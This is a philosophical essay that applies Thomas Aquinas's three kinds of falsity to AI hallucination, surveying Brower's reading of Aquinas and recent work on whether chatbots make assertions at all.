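# Is an AI hallucination a lie? Aquinas's three falsities applied to machine error

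## Aquinas's article on lying and what an AI hallucination is

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported output that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer as an assistant. ChatGPT and Claude are among the best-known products that run on such programs. If someone asks one of them where a minor poet was born, it may confidently name the wrong town. People who have relied on an answer like that sometimes say that the machine lied to them. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about the machine and partly on what a lie is.

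Thomas Aquinas gives one of the most exact accounts of lying in *Summa Theologiae*, the theology textbook he left unfinished at his death in 1274. Question 110 of the second half of the second part (cited as II-II), titled *Lying* in Alfred Freddoso's English translation, opens the discussion of the vices against truthfulness. Its first article distinguishes three things that can be wrong with a statement: what is said is false, the speaker wills to say something false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Aquinas argues that only the will to say something false makes a statement a lie. He was writing about human beings, so applying his account to a language model is an inference that needs its own defence.

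### The article in its own order

In each article of the *Summa*, Aquinas poses a yes-or-no question, gives objections to the answer he will defend, cites an authority for his own side, argues the point, and then replies to the objections. The question here is whether lying is always opposed to truthfulness. Two of the three objections draw on Augustine of Hippo, the Church Father whose books on lying set the terms for later discussion. First, Augustine held that a person who says something true while believing it false is lying, so a lie and a truth can exist together, which opposites cannot do. Second, truthfulness covers deeds as well as words, while lying seems to involve only words. Third, Augustine located the liar's fault in the desire to deceive, which seems to be an offence against benevolence or justice rather than truthfulness. For his own side, Aquinas cites another line of Augustine's,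 that a false statement made with intent to deceive is plainly a lie.

That line combines a falsehood, the act of uttering it, and a purpose. Aquinas spends most of the article separating these parts and deciding which belong to the definition.

Aquinas begins with the claim that a moral act takes its kind (its species) from its object and its end. The end is what the will aims at, and the object is what the outward action bears on directly. If a man gives a beggar a coin so that passers-by will admire him, his object is giving the coin and his end is admiration. The object is related to the end as matter is to form. In Aristotle's terms, a thing's matter is what it consists of, and its form is what makes it the kind of thing it is. So when Aquinas later calls one sort of falsity "formal", he means that it makes the act what it is.

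Aquinas says that truthfulness deals with making something known by means of signs, which he calls a statement (*enuntiatio*). A statement is an act of reason that joins a sign to what it signifies. Animals also make things known, but they do so as a result of acting on natural instinct, without intending to. *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying* (Brower, 2023) gives the example of a vervet monkey that barks when it sees a predator. The bark alerts the troop to a real danger, but on this account it arises from instinct and not from a wish to express a truth. A human statement, in so far as it is a moral act, must be voluntary and depend on what the will intends. Whether a machine's output counts as a statement in this sense is a separate and difficult question.

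What a statement is properly about is the true or the false. A disordered will, Aquinas goes on, can therefore aim at two things: that a falsehood get stated, and that the falsehood have its natural effect, which is that someone ends up deceived. If both aims are present and the statement really is false, the act is false in three ways at once:

- Material falsity (*falsitas materialiter*): the thing said is false.
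- Formal falsity (*formaliter*): the speaker wills to say something false (*voluntas falsum enuntiandi*).
- Effective falsity (*effective*): the speaker intends to produce a false opinion in someone (*intentio fallendi*).

"Effective" here refers to the effect the speaker aims at, whether or not anyone believes him. Brower connects the names of the three falsities with Aristotle's material, formal and efficient causes, but admits that the efficient cause fits least straightforwardly. He also points out that Aquinas switches freely in this passage between *voluntas* (will, desire) and *intentio* (intention), so it doesn't matter which word goes with which falsity.

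Aquinas defines a lie by formal falsity, the will to state what is false. He supports this with etymology, deriving *mendacium*, the Latin for a lie, from speech against the mind (*contra mentem*). On this view, one finds out whether a person has lied by comparing their words with what they believe, rather than with the facts.

Those comparisons can give opposite results in two cases. In one, a person says something false while believing it to be true. Janet Smith, in *Lying*, an essay that challenges Aquinas's ban on all false speech, gives the example of a man who says it is raining because it was when he last looked, though it has since stopped. His statement is materially but not formally false, because he did not intend the falsity. What lies outside the intention is present by accident (*per accidens*), and an accident cannot supply a specific difference, the feature that distinguishes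 one kind of thing from the others in its class. Aquinas writes that such a statement lacks the complete character of a lie, which could suggest that an honest mistake is a lie in some small degree. But his reason suggests otherwise. If the falsity of the words cannot determine what kind of act this is, then the man has performed a different kind of act from the liar's.

In the other crossed case, a person says something he believes is false, and it happens to be true. In Smith's version, somebody who thinks the weather is dry says that it is raining, and a shower has started since he looked. In Brower's version, set in 1942, a householder tells a Nazi search party that there are no Jews in the house, believing that the family he has hidden is still inside, but they have just left. For Aquinas both speakers have lied. Their acts have falsity in themselves (*per se*) and truth only by accident.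 Brower adds in support that lying is voluntary and within our control. If a lie also had to be false in fact, it would often be a matter of luck whether a person had told one.

The older Dominican translation, which circulates widely online, gives the speaker in the reversed case "the will to deceive", but the Latin has *voluntatem falsum dicendi*, the will to say what is false. Freddoso's version keeps to the Latin. The mistranslation puts the third falsity into the definition of the second. Smith repeats the phrase and concludes that the intention to deceive is what makes a falsehood a lie, which Aquinas contradicts in the sentence after the mistranslated one.

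In that sentence, Aquinas places the intention to deceive outside the definition of lying. He says it belongs to a certain perfection or completion of the lie, and he draws a comparison with a heavy body. In the physics of his time, such a body has a form by which it tends downward. If someone holds it up by force, it does not fall, but it is still a heavy body, because a thing belongs to its species through having the form, even when the form's effect is lacking. Deceiving is likewise an effect of lying, so a speaker who says what he believes is false still lies, even if he doesn't intend to fool anybody.

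Aquinas applies this two articles later, in a reply that Freddoso translates in *Lying*. He says a humorous lie is by its kind a deceptive act, even though the joker does not intend to deceive and tells it in a way that keeps anyone from believing it. He still calls it a lie and a sin. In *On Lying*, written about 395, Augustine had set jokes aside on the ground that nobody has ever counted them as lies.

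Aquinas answers the objection that a lie can coexist with a truth by saying that we judge a thing more by what is in it formally and in itself than by what is in it materially and by accident. Saying something true while meaning to say something false is therefore more opposed to truthfulness, taken as a moral virtue, than saying something false while meaning to say something true. Aquinas is ranking the acts of speakers, not their usefulness to listeners. A listener who only wants to know about the weather would rather hear the true sentence, but the speaker who meant to say something false has still spoken against his own mind. To the objection about deeds, Aquinas replies that "words" covers signs of every sort, so a person who meant to signify something false by a nod would also be lying. To the objection about the desire to deceive, he repeats that this desire completes a lie without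 belonging to its species, just as an effect does not belong to the species of its cause.

### Brower's schema and the eight combinations

Brower, a philosopher at Purdue University, restates all this in the form that present-day philosophers use for definitions. He starts with assertion, his translation of *enuntiatio*. A subject S asserts a proposition p if and only if S performs some observable action and does so intending to express that p. Nothing in this schema requires that S want to be believed, or that anyone be listening. An assertion is truthful when S believes that p is true, and untruthful when S believes that p is false. Lying is then simply untruthful assertion:

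S lies if and only if S asserts p and S believes that p is false.

Brower's schema differs slightly from Aquinas's wording, replacing the will to say what is false with a belief that it is false. The two are equivalent if a person who knowingly asserts what he thinks is false thereby wills to say something false, which seems right for ordinary cases.

The schema also has a gap that Brower does not discuss. Some assertions are neither truthful nor untruthful, since a person can assert something without believing it either true or false. A student with no idea what the capital of Australia is may answer "Sydney" in a firm voice. She believes neither that it is Sydney nor that it isn't, so by the definition she has neither lied nor asserted truthfully. This is a minor problem among human speakers, but it may be the normal case for a machine that answers nearly every question put to it.

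Brower concludes from the definitions that material falsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for lying, while formal falsity is both. Effective falsity is sufficient but not necessary, so anyone who makes an assertion in order to deceive has lied, though a person can also lie without trying to deceive.

Neither he nor Aquinas lists all eight combinations of the three features, each of which can be present or absent. The verdicts below come from applying the definition of lying by formal falsity to each combination.

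| | Is the thing said false? (material) | Does the speaker will to say something false? (formal) | Does the speaker intend to deceive? (effective) | A lie? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A boy who broke a window tells his father that the wind did it, hoping his father will believe him. |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A girl who stole some gum says "No, I didn't" to parents who, as she knows, saw her take it. |
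| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A man who thinks the sky is clear tells his wife that it is raining, to keep her at home, and it has just begun to rain. |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes | A clerk who thinks his bus ran on time, and thinks his manager knows it, says for form's sake that the bus was late, and it was. |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No | A woman says that the shop is open because it always opens on Mondays, and today it has closed for a funeral. |
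| 6 | No | No | No | No | A woman looks out at the rain and says that it is raining. |
| 7 | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the case can occur | A boy with unfinished homework says "I did some maths this morning" so that his father will think it finished; he believes his words, but he has muddled the days and did the maths yesterday. |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | No, if the case can occur | The boy says the same thing for the same purpose, and he did do some maths this morning. |

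Brower uses the girl with the gum, in row 2, to show that someone can make an assertion, and lie, with no hope of deceiving. Row 5 is an honest mistake, and row 6 is ordinary truthful speech.

Brower holds that rows 7 and 8 are empty. He takes Aquinas to be committed to the claim that nobody can make an intentionally deceptive assertion without lying, and he defends this claim by appealing to what a speaker conveys indirectly. Someone who answers an invitation to the cinema with "I've got to work" directly expresses that he has to work and indirectly expresses that he can't come. In the same way, the boy in row 8 directly asserts that he did some maths and indirectly asserts that he has finished his homework. He believes the indirect assertion is false, so formal falsity is present and the example belongs in row 1.

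This is Brower's argument, and he says that Aquinas does not address the objection it answers. It works well for the boy but less well for a case in *On Lying*. Augustine imagines a man who knows that there are robbers on a road and tells this to a traveller who distrusts him, expecting the traveller to disbelieve the warning and walk into them. The man says something true, believes it, and says it to deceive. It is hard to interpret him as indirectly asserting that the road is safe, because he is counting on the traveller to reject whatever he asserts. If he isn't asserting that, row 8 has at least one example. Augustine left open whether the man had lied. He had not lied by the strict wording of Aquinas's definition, though he acted wickedly.

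### How a language model produces text, and what "hallucination" names

A language model works on text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes each token's probability of coming next, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, which get their values in training. In the first phase, pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the program gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. In the second, post-training, developers adjust them further, using sample answers and scores for better and worse responses, until the program replies to questions the way an assistant would. Developers often connect the model to a search engine or a database as well. But the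 basic loop has no separate step that checks a sentence against the world before the user sees it, and the same procedure can produce either the poet's real birthplace or a wrong one.

The term "hallucination" comes from medicine, where it means a sensory experience with no external cause. In AI it has a different meaning, and definitions vary. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the broad usage as "plausible yet nonfactual content" that a model produces in reply to a question, often with no indication that the content is made up. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, also counts output that looks credible but is unfaithful to the material the user supplied, and it sorts the possible failures into eleven fine-grained categories. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, has three main classes (errors of fact, errors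 of faithfulness and logical fallacies) and follows hallucinations through both phases of training. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to unify the competing definitions by defining hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that is visible to the user. The "world" here is whatever a given test takes as its reference, such as a knowledge base or a document to be summarised. The paper also says that the problem persists in the most advanced systems.

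None of these definitions mentions a will to say something false or an intention to deceive. *HAD* and the taxonomy describe only the output, which looks right but isn't. Liu and colleagues trace the fault to the program's mistaken picture of the world, which the output reveals. In Aquinas's terms, which they do not use, a hallucination would resemble row 5 of the table, the woman who thinks the shop is open. Her words agree with her mind, but her mind is wrong about the world. This comparison, which many people would probably accept as settling whether a hallucination is a lie, assumes that a language model makes statements and that it holds some of them to be true, and nobody has yet shown either.

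A hallucinated output has at least material falsity if the program states something false. If the output is closer to the monkey's bark than to a statement, even material falsity, as Aquinas defines it, may not apply, and the output would be false only in the looser way that a stopped clock is wrong. Formal falsity would require something in the machine that could count as its own mind, for the words to go against. Effective falsity would require an aim, in the program or in somebody behind it. The table also uses the same "no" for two quite different conditions, since the woman with the shop believes what she says, while the student who says "Sydney" has no belief on the matter. The case divides into five questions, each of which partly depends on the ones before it.

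1. Does the machine state anything? A statement, for Aquinas, is an act of reason that joins a sign to what it signifies, and the three falsities are falsities of statements.
2. Is what it says false? Some of the outputs that researchers call hallucinations are unsupported, or unfaithful to a source, and may for all that be true.
3. Did the speaker say it against its own mind? This is the test for formal falsity, and so for lying.
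4. Did anyone mean it to deceive? A yes here would not by itself show that there was a lie, on Aquinas's definition, though it would on Brower's reading of him.
5. Did the speaker present a guess as knowledge? This goes beyond the three falsities. Augustine observed that a person who thinks he knows what he does not know is at fault even when he tells no lie, and even when what he says turns out to be true.

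## First question: does the machine state anything?

Aquinas attributes material falsity to a statement, and he has already explained what stating involves. A sentence that disagrees with a fact is therefore not enough, although material falsity looks like the easiest of the three falsities to establish. If a language model states nothing, its hallucinations can be neither lies nor honest mistakes, because both are statements.

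Aquinas assigns the joining of sign and thing to reason because, as he says in *Lying*, to represent anything is to bring things together, which is the work of reason. But he requires a statement to be voluntary only "insofar as" it is a moral act. On this account, joining sign and thing makes something a statement, and willing makes it an act that deserves praise or blame. One could therefore at least imagine something that joined sign and thing without willing it, though Aquinas considers only rational beings and animals.

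The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability. The comparison fits Aquinas's remark that animals make things known by instinct. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Austriaco (2025), in *Not Every Deliberately Willed Spoken Falsehood Is a Lie*, cites experiments in which researchers played back the calls and the monkeys responded appropriately to each. A loudspeaker can evidently raise the alarm about a leopard when there is no leopard nearby. The alarm misleads the monkeys that hear it, but neither the loudspeaker nor any monkey has stated a falsehood.

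The monkey barks because it has seen a leopard, whereas a language model that names a poet's birthplace has encountered only text about the poet and the town. But the model's output, unlike a bark, has a subject and a predicate, and people disagree about how strongly this suggests that the model is stating something.

### Sentences with no speaker behind them

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software developer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA had a soul. Lazzari (2024), a theologian at Duquesne University, uses Aquinas to answer him in *AI/ML Chatbots’ Souls, or Transformers*. He first builds a Thomist argument that the chatbot has a soul, then rebuts it. In this argument, people know universals, such as what it is to be a cat, as well as particular cats. A universal is not a physical object, so the power to know it cannot be physical either, and a being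 with an immaterial power has an immaterial soul. Some recent Thomists, among them David Braine and Robert Sokolowski, hold that the clearest sign of this knowledge is predication, in which a speaker attributes a general quality to a particular thing. Chatbots produce sentences of that form, so they would seem to have immaterial souls.

Lazzari was writing about souls, not lying, so applying his argument to Aquinas's article takes a short inference. Someone who says that the book is blue joins signs to a thing by predicating, so if chatbots do not predicate, they do not state anything.

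Lazzari first considers an objection from Gyula Klima, a historian of medieval philosophy. Klima argues that a computer processes everything in a material medium, so any universality in its information is borrowed from the concepts of the people who use it. Lazzari sees that a defender of the chatbot could reply that human speech also involves electrical and chemical activity in a material brain, and Thomists don't conclude from this that humans lack an intellect. Running on material servers might not rule out an intellect either, so Lazzari turns to whether chatbots predicate at all.

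Here he relies on Bender and another linguist, Alexander Koller. They distinguish linguistic form, such as observable marks or sounds, from meaning, which connects form to what somebody is trying to communicate, an intention that lies outside language. Engineers might train a model on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. If they then show it pictures of dogs and ask how many of the dogs are jumping, the model has no way to match the words to the right picture, however much text it has processed. Lazzari finds the same requirement in Aquinas, for whom people get their universals by abstracting them from particular things they have sensed. In Sokolowski's example, someone sees a book, attends to its colour, turns back to the whole book and takes the colour as belonging to it, and only then has "the book is blue" to express. A program that skips these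 steps can still produce the words, but it attributes nothing to anything, whether its answer is correct or a hallucination.

The photograph argument is an objection to text-only systems. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that most leading systems already process audio and video as well as text, so the objection no longer applies to them. Developers train such systems on pictures together with words about the pictures, which is the link that Bender and Koller left out.

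Lazzari has another argument, which does not depend on the lack of pictures. Jude Chua Soo Meng asked whether training might put concepts into a machine directly, as Aquinas thought God puts them into angels. Both men answer no, arguing that the program only calculates how likely one part of its data is to go with another and never grasps the whole. In a lecture at the University of Houston, Lazzari (2025) still argued that AI lacks genuine abstraction. This argument is harder to refute than the photograph argument, but partly because no performance could count against it. Lazzari holds that even a chatbot with a complete mastery of language would have given no proof of an immaterial intellect. Readers who suspect that enough of the right calculation is itself a grasp of the whole will find little here to change their minds.

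*Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakaluk, 2026), an address to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas in Rome, approaches the question through self-contradiction. Michael Pakaluk, a professor at the Catholic University of America, maintains that an AI understands nothing and predicts the speech of those who do. When people discover that they have contradicted themselves about something important, they may feel ashamed, look away, or spend years working out which belief to give up, because both beliefs were theirs. In Plato, Socrates tells an opponent that he will have achieved nothing unless he makes the opponent himself the one witness to his words. Pakaluk says an AI can never be a witness in this sense.

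Pakaluk does not discuss hallucination, but his view has an odd consequence for it. If a user asks twice for the poet's birthplace and gets Leeds the first time and Hull the second, the answers contradict each other, but the machine has not contradicted itself, because it asserted neither. Some of his evidence for this is weak. He reports that he could prompt an AI to affirm a contradiction as a step in a discourse, and takes this to show that nothing in the AI has to avoid contradiction. But logic teachers also write contradictions on the blackboard, and Pakaluk himself writes "Snow is white, and snow is not white" to make a point. He also claims that AI has no goal of truth, either by nature or by design, and only the operational goal of predicting the next token. That fairly describes pre-training but leaves out post-training, in which developers may reward correct answers.

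In *Words Without Knowledge* (2026), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Rituparna Roy and Paula Oliveira e Silva draw on Augustine to argue that a language model is a sophisticated user of signs that understands none of them. In his dialogue *On the Teacher*, Augustine held that signs can direct the mind towards things but cannot give it knowledge. He thought nobody can recognise a sign as a sign without already knowing what it means, and that this knowledge comes from within, through illumination by Christ as a teacher inside the mind. Roy and Oliveira e Silva think the distinction between using signs and understanding them can be kept without the theology. In Aquinas's terms, which are not theirs, the model would have the signs but lack the joining.

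A self-described Wittgensteinian objected in the comments under the post that thought experiments such as John Searle's Chinese room assume, rather than show, that mastering the rules of a language falls short of knowing what its words mean. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The commenter argued that human beings may need lived experience to master the rules, but a language model may have mastered them from text alone, and in that case it may understand. The commenter added that the Wittgensteinian tradition did not overlook the idea of an inner awareness of meaning, since Wittgenstein attacked it.

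The objection also applies to Aquinas's account of lying. According to an essay in Commonweal, Wittgenstein rejected the idea that meaning is already in the mind before words express it. Aquinas holds much the same idea. He calls words natural signs of acts of understanding, and he distinguishes a liar from an honest speaker by comparing what they say with what is in their mind. A convinced Wittgensteinian would have to rework Aquinas's account before asking whether it fits a machine.

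In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a more severe conclusion without any theology. They argue that outputs need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. If they are right, a chatbot's output "The poet was born in Leeds" is not even false, because it has no literal meaning. Readers supply one without noticing.

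### A person's statement made through a machine

Some machine speech plainly has a human speaker. A recorded voice telling passengers to mind the gap delivers the railway's warning, and a phone reading out a text message delivers the sender's words. Philosophers call it proxy assertion when one party asserts something through another. The best-known version for machines is Nickel's, which Williams and Bayne describe. A father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The girl does the talking, but responsibility for what she says traces back to her father, and he is the one who makes the request.

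Williams and Bayne doubt that the proxy theory fits chatbots. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, nobody is in the father's place, since an algorithm generates the answer and no human has decided what it will say. They also borrow a dilemma from the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit, and a chatbot seems to do more than that. But a proxy with some freedom in speaking for somebody else makes her own assertions about what that person thinks, so she needs the same abilities that the proxy theory was meant to do without.

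Hallucination makes the comparison with a messenger fit even less well. If the girl forgets her errand and asks for sugar, her father has not asked for sugar. Likewise, an invented answer is the sort of output that nobody behind the machine had in mind. The exception is an organisation that endorses its system's outputs in advance. Green and Michel imagine a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines on the department's behalf. If that system fines a driver for passing a red light that was green, the department has stated something false without willing to. This is material falsity in Aquinas's strict sense, and it belongs to the department. The same is true of a user who believes a chatbot's wrong answer, copies it into a letter and signs it.

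### Stating in a functional sense

A chatbot usually doesn't answer on anyone else's behalf, so if its reply contains a statement, the machine must be the one making it.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A thing's function is roughly what it is for, given how it came about, as a heart is for pumping blood. Pre-training alone gives a model's outputs the function of being probable text. But if developers then train the model for correctness, or for agreement with a source, its outputs may acquire the function of describing things as they are.

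The demand for sanctions comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions for it: listeners must be able to track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn grant that people can track how reliable a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since human ratings shape them in post-training. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism, in a way, but few people would call its readings assertions. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it, and they see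 little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

Williams and Bayne accept most of these observations and draw a milder conclusion. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" may have a shaky grasp of words, beliefs, other minds and the rules of conversation. They call her a proto-asserter, someone on the way to becoming a full asserter. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though not at the same stage. Chatbots have some features of assertion and others only partly. Post-training may give their outputs the function of informing people. They switch between modes such as answering, recommending, quoting and pretending. They can also give reasons for a claim when a user challenges it and withdraw it when the user shows it is unsupported, which no thermometer does. Williams and Bayne add that if the self-cleaning thermometer had all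 these abilities too, the intuition that it asserts nothing would begin to weaken.

They also argue that researchers who worry about hallucinations, meaning falsehoods that a model presents as facts, already assume that a model presents some outputs as facts and others not. The usual definition of a hallucination therefore suggests that machines state things, but doesn't establish it, because "present" doesn't always mean "state". People say that a mirage presents water where there is none, without inferring that the desert has made a claim.

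Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, is more sceptical. He agrees that pointing out that machines lack beliefs and intentions settles little. A defender can call their output "quasi-assertion" and reply that it passes on information just as human assertion does. An airport announcement, for example, informs travellers equally well whether a person or a computer produces the words. Almotahari replies that people pass on knowledge to one another by cooperating. A cooperative speaker considers the listener's goal and acts on it, an attitude he calls discursive respect. People who receive this respect owe it in return. He argues that nobody owes it to a present-day language model, so language models do not have this attitude, and without it they cannot cooperate or assert. This will not persuade a reader who is unsure whether people owe language models such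 respect. Almotahari's "assertion" is also narrower than Aquinas's "statement". He means speech that passes on knowledge through cooperation, whereas on Brower's reading of Aquinas a person can state something with nobody there to hear it.

If a machine does state something, we still have to ask whether the program, the hardware or something else does the stating. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that users deal with quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Each is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. This would give a different account of the case where the machine said the poet was born in Leeds on one occasion and in Hull on another. On this account, if the two answers came in separate conversations, two quasi-agents disagreed and neither contradicted itself.

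It is hard to say how much of this Aquinas could accept. The features Butlin and Viebahn find missing, such as interests and caring about something, are close to what he would put under the will, and he holds that a statement requires a will insofar as it is a moral act. Someone might read that qualification as allowing statements that are not moral acts, and count a chatbot's answer as one. The answer could then be materially false in a reduced but real sense, and whether it could be anything worse would depend on whether the machine has a will. The harder requirement is the joining of sign and thing. Williams and Bayne credit chatbots with a partial understanding of many words, and partial understanding seems to be enough for making mistakes. A small child who points at a rhinoceros and says "dino!" knows very little about dinosaurs, but most parents would say she got it wrong.

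### A false sentence, a false statement and a false thing

Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. Suppose they spell "Lagos is the capital of Chad" instead. A passer-by who calls the sentence false is right, because as a piece of English it disagrees with the facts. But nobody has made a false statement, since ants do not mean anything by their tracks. People who call a hallucination false often mean no more than the passer-by does, and only someone who holds that the output has no literal meaning needs to disagree. Aquinas's material falsity also requires somebody to state the sentence.

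Aquinas holds in the first part of the *Summa*, where he asks whether created truth is eternal (question 16, article 7), that truth belongs properly to an intellect. Spoken words are called true only because they signify a truth in somebody's intellect, just as urine is called healthy only because it indicates the health of the animal it came from. By the same reasoning, words are false because they signify a mistake in somebody's mind. If a language model has no mind, its words are like a liquid that a chemist has mixed to look like healthy urine. A doctor might read the liquid as a sign of health, but there is no animal whose health it could indicate.

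In the next question (question 17, article 1), Aquinas asks whether things, as distinct from thoughts and words, can be false. He answers that natural things, strictly speaking, cannot, since each is what it is. But he allows that people call a thing false when its appearance tends to give them a false opinion. His example is gall, which is called false honey because it looks like honey. Such things give occasion for error through their likeness to something else, but they do not deceive by their nature.

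A hallucination matches this description well. It has the grammar, tone and level of detail of a correct answer, because the same procedure produces both. If the machine states nothing, its falsity consists only in this likeness. The words express nobody's error and go against nobody's belief, but a reader who judges by appearances, as Aquinas thinks people naturally do, ends up believing something untrue. So a hallucination would be false in the way that gall is false honey, and would not have even the first of the three falsities. Almotahari suggests in a footnote that language models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators and not informants. A person can read the time from a clock without the clock telling them anything. On that view a hallucination is a wrong reading, and one that is hard to detect. One taste is enough to tell gall from honey, but somebody has to look up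 a birthplace to find out that it is wrong.

The same article also discusses manufactured things, which are a closer match for a machine than gall is. An artefact depends on the mind of its maker, and Aquinas calls it false without qualification if it falls short of the form the craft requires. A chatbot's answer is the product of a craft, so whether a hallucination is false in this sense depends on what the craft is for. If Pakaluk is right that the only goal is to predict the next token, an invented birthplace may be sound work, but if post-training gives the outputs a descriptive function, as Butlin and Viebahn think it may, the invented birthplace is defective by the standards of its craft. One can reach that verdict without deciding whether the machine states anything.

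### Stories, role-play and drafts

Even people who can state things don't do so every time they speak. Austriaco, a Dominican who teaches biology and theology in Manila, makes this central to his account of lying. He starts from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who classified utterances by what speakers do with them. Searle's list has assertions, attempts to get somebody to do something, commitments such as promises, expressions of feeling, and declarations that make something so, such as marriage vows. Austriaco puts this in Aristotle's terms: the words are the matter of the act and the kind of act is its form, so the same words can serve in different acts. A doctor who asks a patient "How are you doing today?" wants information, but the same doctor uses the same words to greet a colleague. A patient who says he feels sick when he feels well has lied, while a colleague who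 says she is well when she feels sick has only returned a greeting.

Austriaco defines a lie as a disordered assertion, so words that are not assertions cannot be lies. He applies this to Balderdash, a game in which players invent definitions for rare words, and to wartime spies and a householder whom the Gestapo ask about a family's whereabouts. John Skalko, another Thomist, holds that the one primary purpose of speech is to convey what is on the speaker's mind, and asks who decides when listeners may no longer expect the truth. Austriaco answers that social convention decides. That answer works better for Balderdash than for the Gestapo officer, who wants to know where the family is and has not agreed to any convention that would let the householder answer falsely.

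Aquinas's own exemption is narrower. In his article on whether every lie is a sin, he denies that the exaggerations in Scripture are lies. He quotes Augustine's view that a figurative expression states whatever its audience ought to understand by it. A mother who tells her son that she has asked him a thousand times to shut the door has stated that she has asked him often, which is true. Aquinas does not extend this to joking lies, so he does not deny that playful speech in general states something. He allows only that a speaker's statement may differ from the literal sense of the words.

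Either way, false sentences in a story that the user asked for, such as a fable with a talking fox, are not hallucinations. Williams and Bayne use this as evidence for the functional view, since people worry much less about false sentences after a request for a short fictional story than after a request for information. But the kind of speech can change during a conversation, as Austriaco notices. A coach may exaggerate his team's abilities before a championship game without lying, but if a player asks the score of their last victory, the coach has to give the real one. Similarly, a novelist writing a detective story with a chatbot may stop to ask what year Scotland Yard began keeping fingerprints. The novelist wants the real year, so a wrong year in the reply is a hallucination, even if the next paragraph returns to the plot.

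For Austriaco, the speaker gives words their form, and the context lets other people recognise it. With a chatbot, the form seems to depend mostly on the user's request, which can be ambiguous. A law student who asks for an example of a case where a court excused a late payment may get a case that never happened. The case could be an excellent illustration, but it is false as a report. Some hallucinations may come from this kind of confusion, where the program gives an illustration and the user wanted a fact. A notice on the page that the chatbot can make mistakes does not turn its answers into fiction. Austriaco's rule requires both parties to know that they are playing, and a person asking for the time of a train is not playing.

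Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. On this view, users pretend that there is somebody to talk to, and the program is their prop, much as a cardboard box can be a fire engine. Every hallucination would then occur inside a fiction. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, although a chatbot is in substance much closer to a human speaker. Another problem is that people act on a chatbot's answers, for example by going to the station to catch a train at the time it gave them, whereas children don't expect the cardboard box to put out a real fire.

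Drafts are different again, because the user may later adopt the words. A job applicant asks for a covering letter and gets one that mentions three years in Lisbon, where he has never lived. Even if the machine can state things, nobody has stated this yet, because the letter is a proposal for what he might say. If he sends it without noticing the error, he states something materially false, and if he notices and sends it anyway, he lies. An invented footnote in a draft essay is harder to classify. The student can adopt or discard the draft, but she will probably take the footnote as information that the book exists, not as a suggestion, and look for it in the library.

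## Second question: is what it says false?

A statement in a chatbot's answer has material falsity if things are not as it states them, whether the statement belongs to the machine or to a person who adopts its words. In the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas accepts an old definition of truth, which the Dominican translation on New Advent, *Question 16. Truth*, gives as "the equation of thought and thing". A thought is true if it agrees with the thing it is about, and words take their truth from thoughts. Following Aristotle, Aquinas adds that the thing comes first, since a thought or word is true "from the fact that a thing is". To find out whether a poet was born in Leeds, one therefore has to establish where his mother gave birth, usually from a register or another record that goes back to the event.

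In the next article Aquinas places truth in judgement, where the intellect applies a predicate to a subject or denies it. "Leeds" alone is not a judgement, but as a reply to "Where was the poet born?" it is short for one. A long answer may contain dozens of judgements, and a checker has to separate them before comparing them with the facts. If a page of biography gets the birthplace wrong and everything else right, it contains one material falsity, and it would be equally misleading to call the whole page true or false.

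Fluency is not enough to meet this standard, because it is a feature of the words alone. A confident, well-written sentence seems true, but Aquinas argues against ancient philosophers who held that whatever seems true is true. On their view, two contradictory claims would both be true if each seemed true to someone. If one user reads that the poet came from Leeds and another reads that he came from Hull, at least one has read something false, however well written both answers are.

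Consistency doesn't show that an answer is true either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a detection method that compares several independently generated passages without consulting any outside source. Disagreement between the passages is a reason for suspicion, but models also reproduce popular misconceptions and can repeat the same one in every passage.

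Agreement with a supplied document is closer to the standard, but it still only compares the output with another text. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot to summarize an old leaflet, and regulators have since halved the dose it recommends. The sentence "The leaflet recommends two tablets" is true, but "The correct dose is two tablets" is false, though it follows the leaflet exactly. If the leaflet serves as the "world" for the test, as the definition by Liu and colleagues allows, neither sentence is a hallucination. By Aquinas's standard, the second is materially false.

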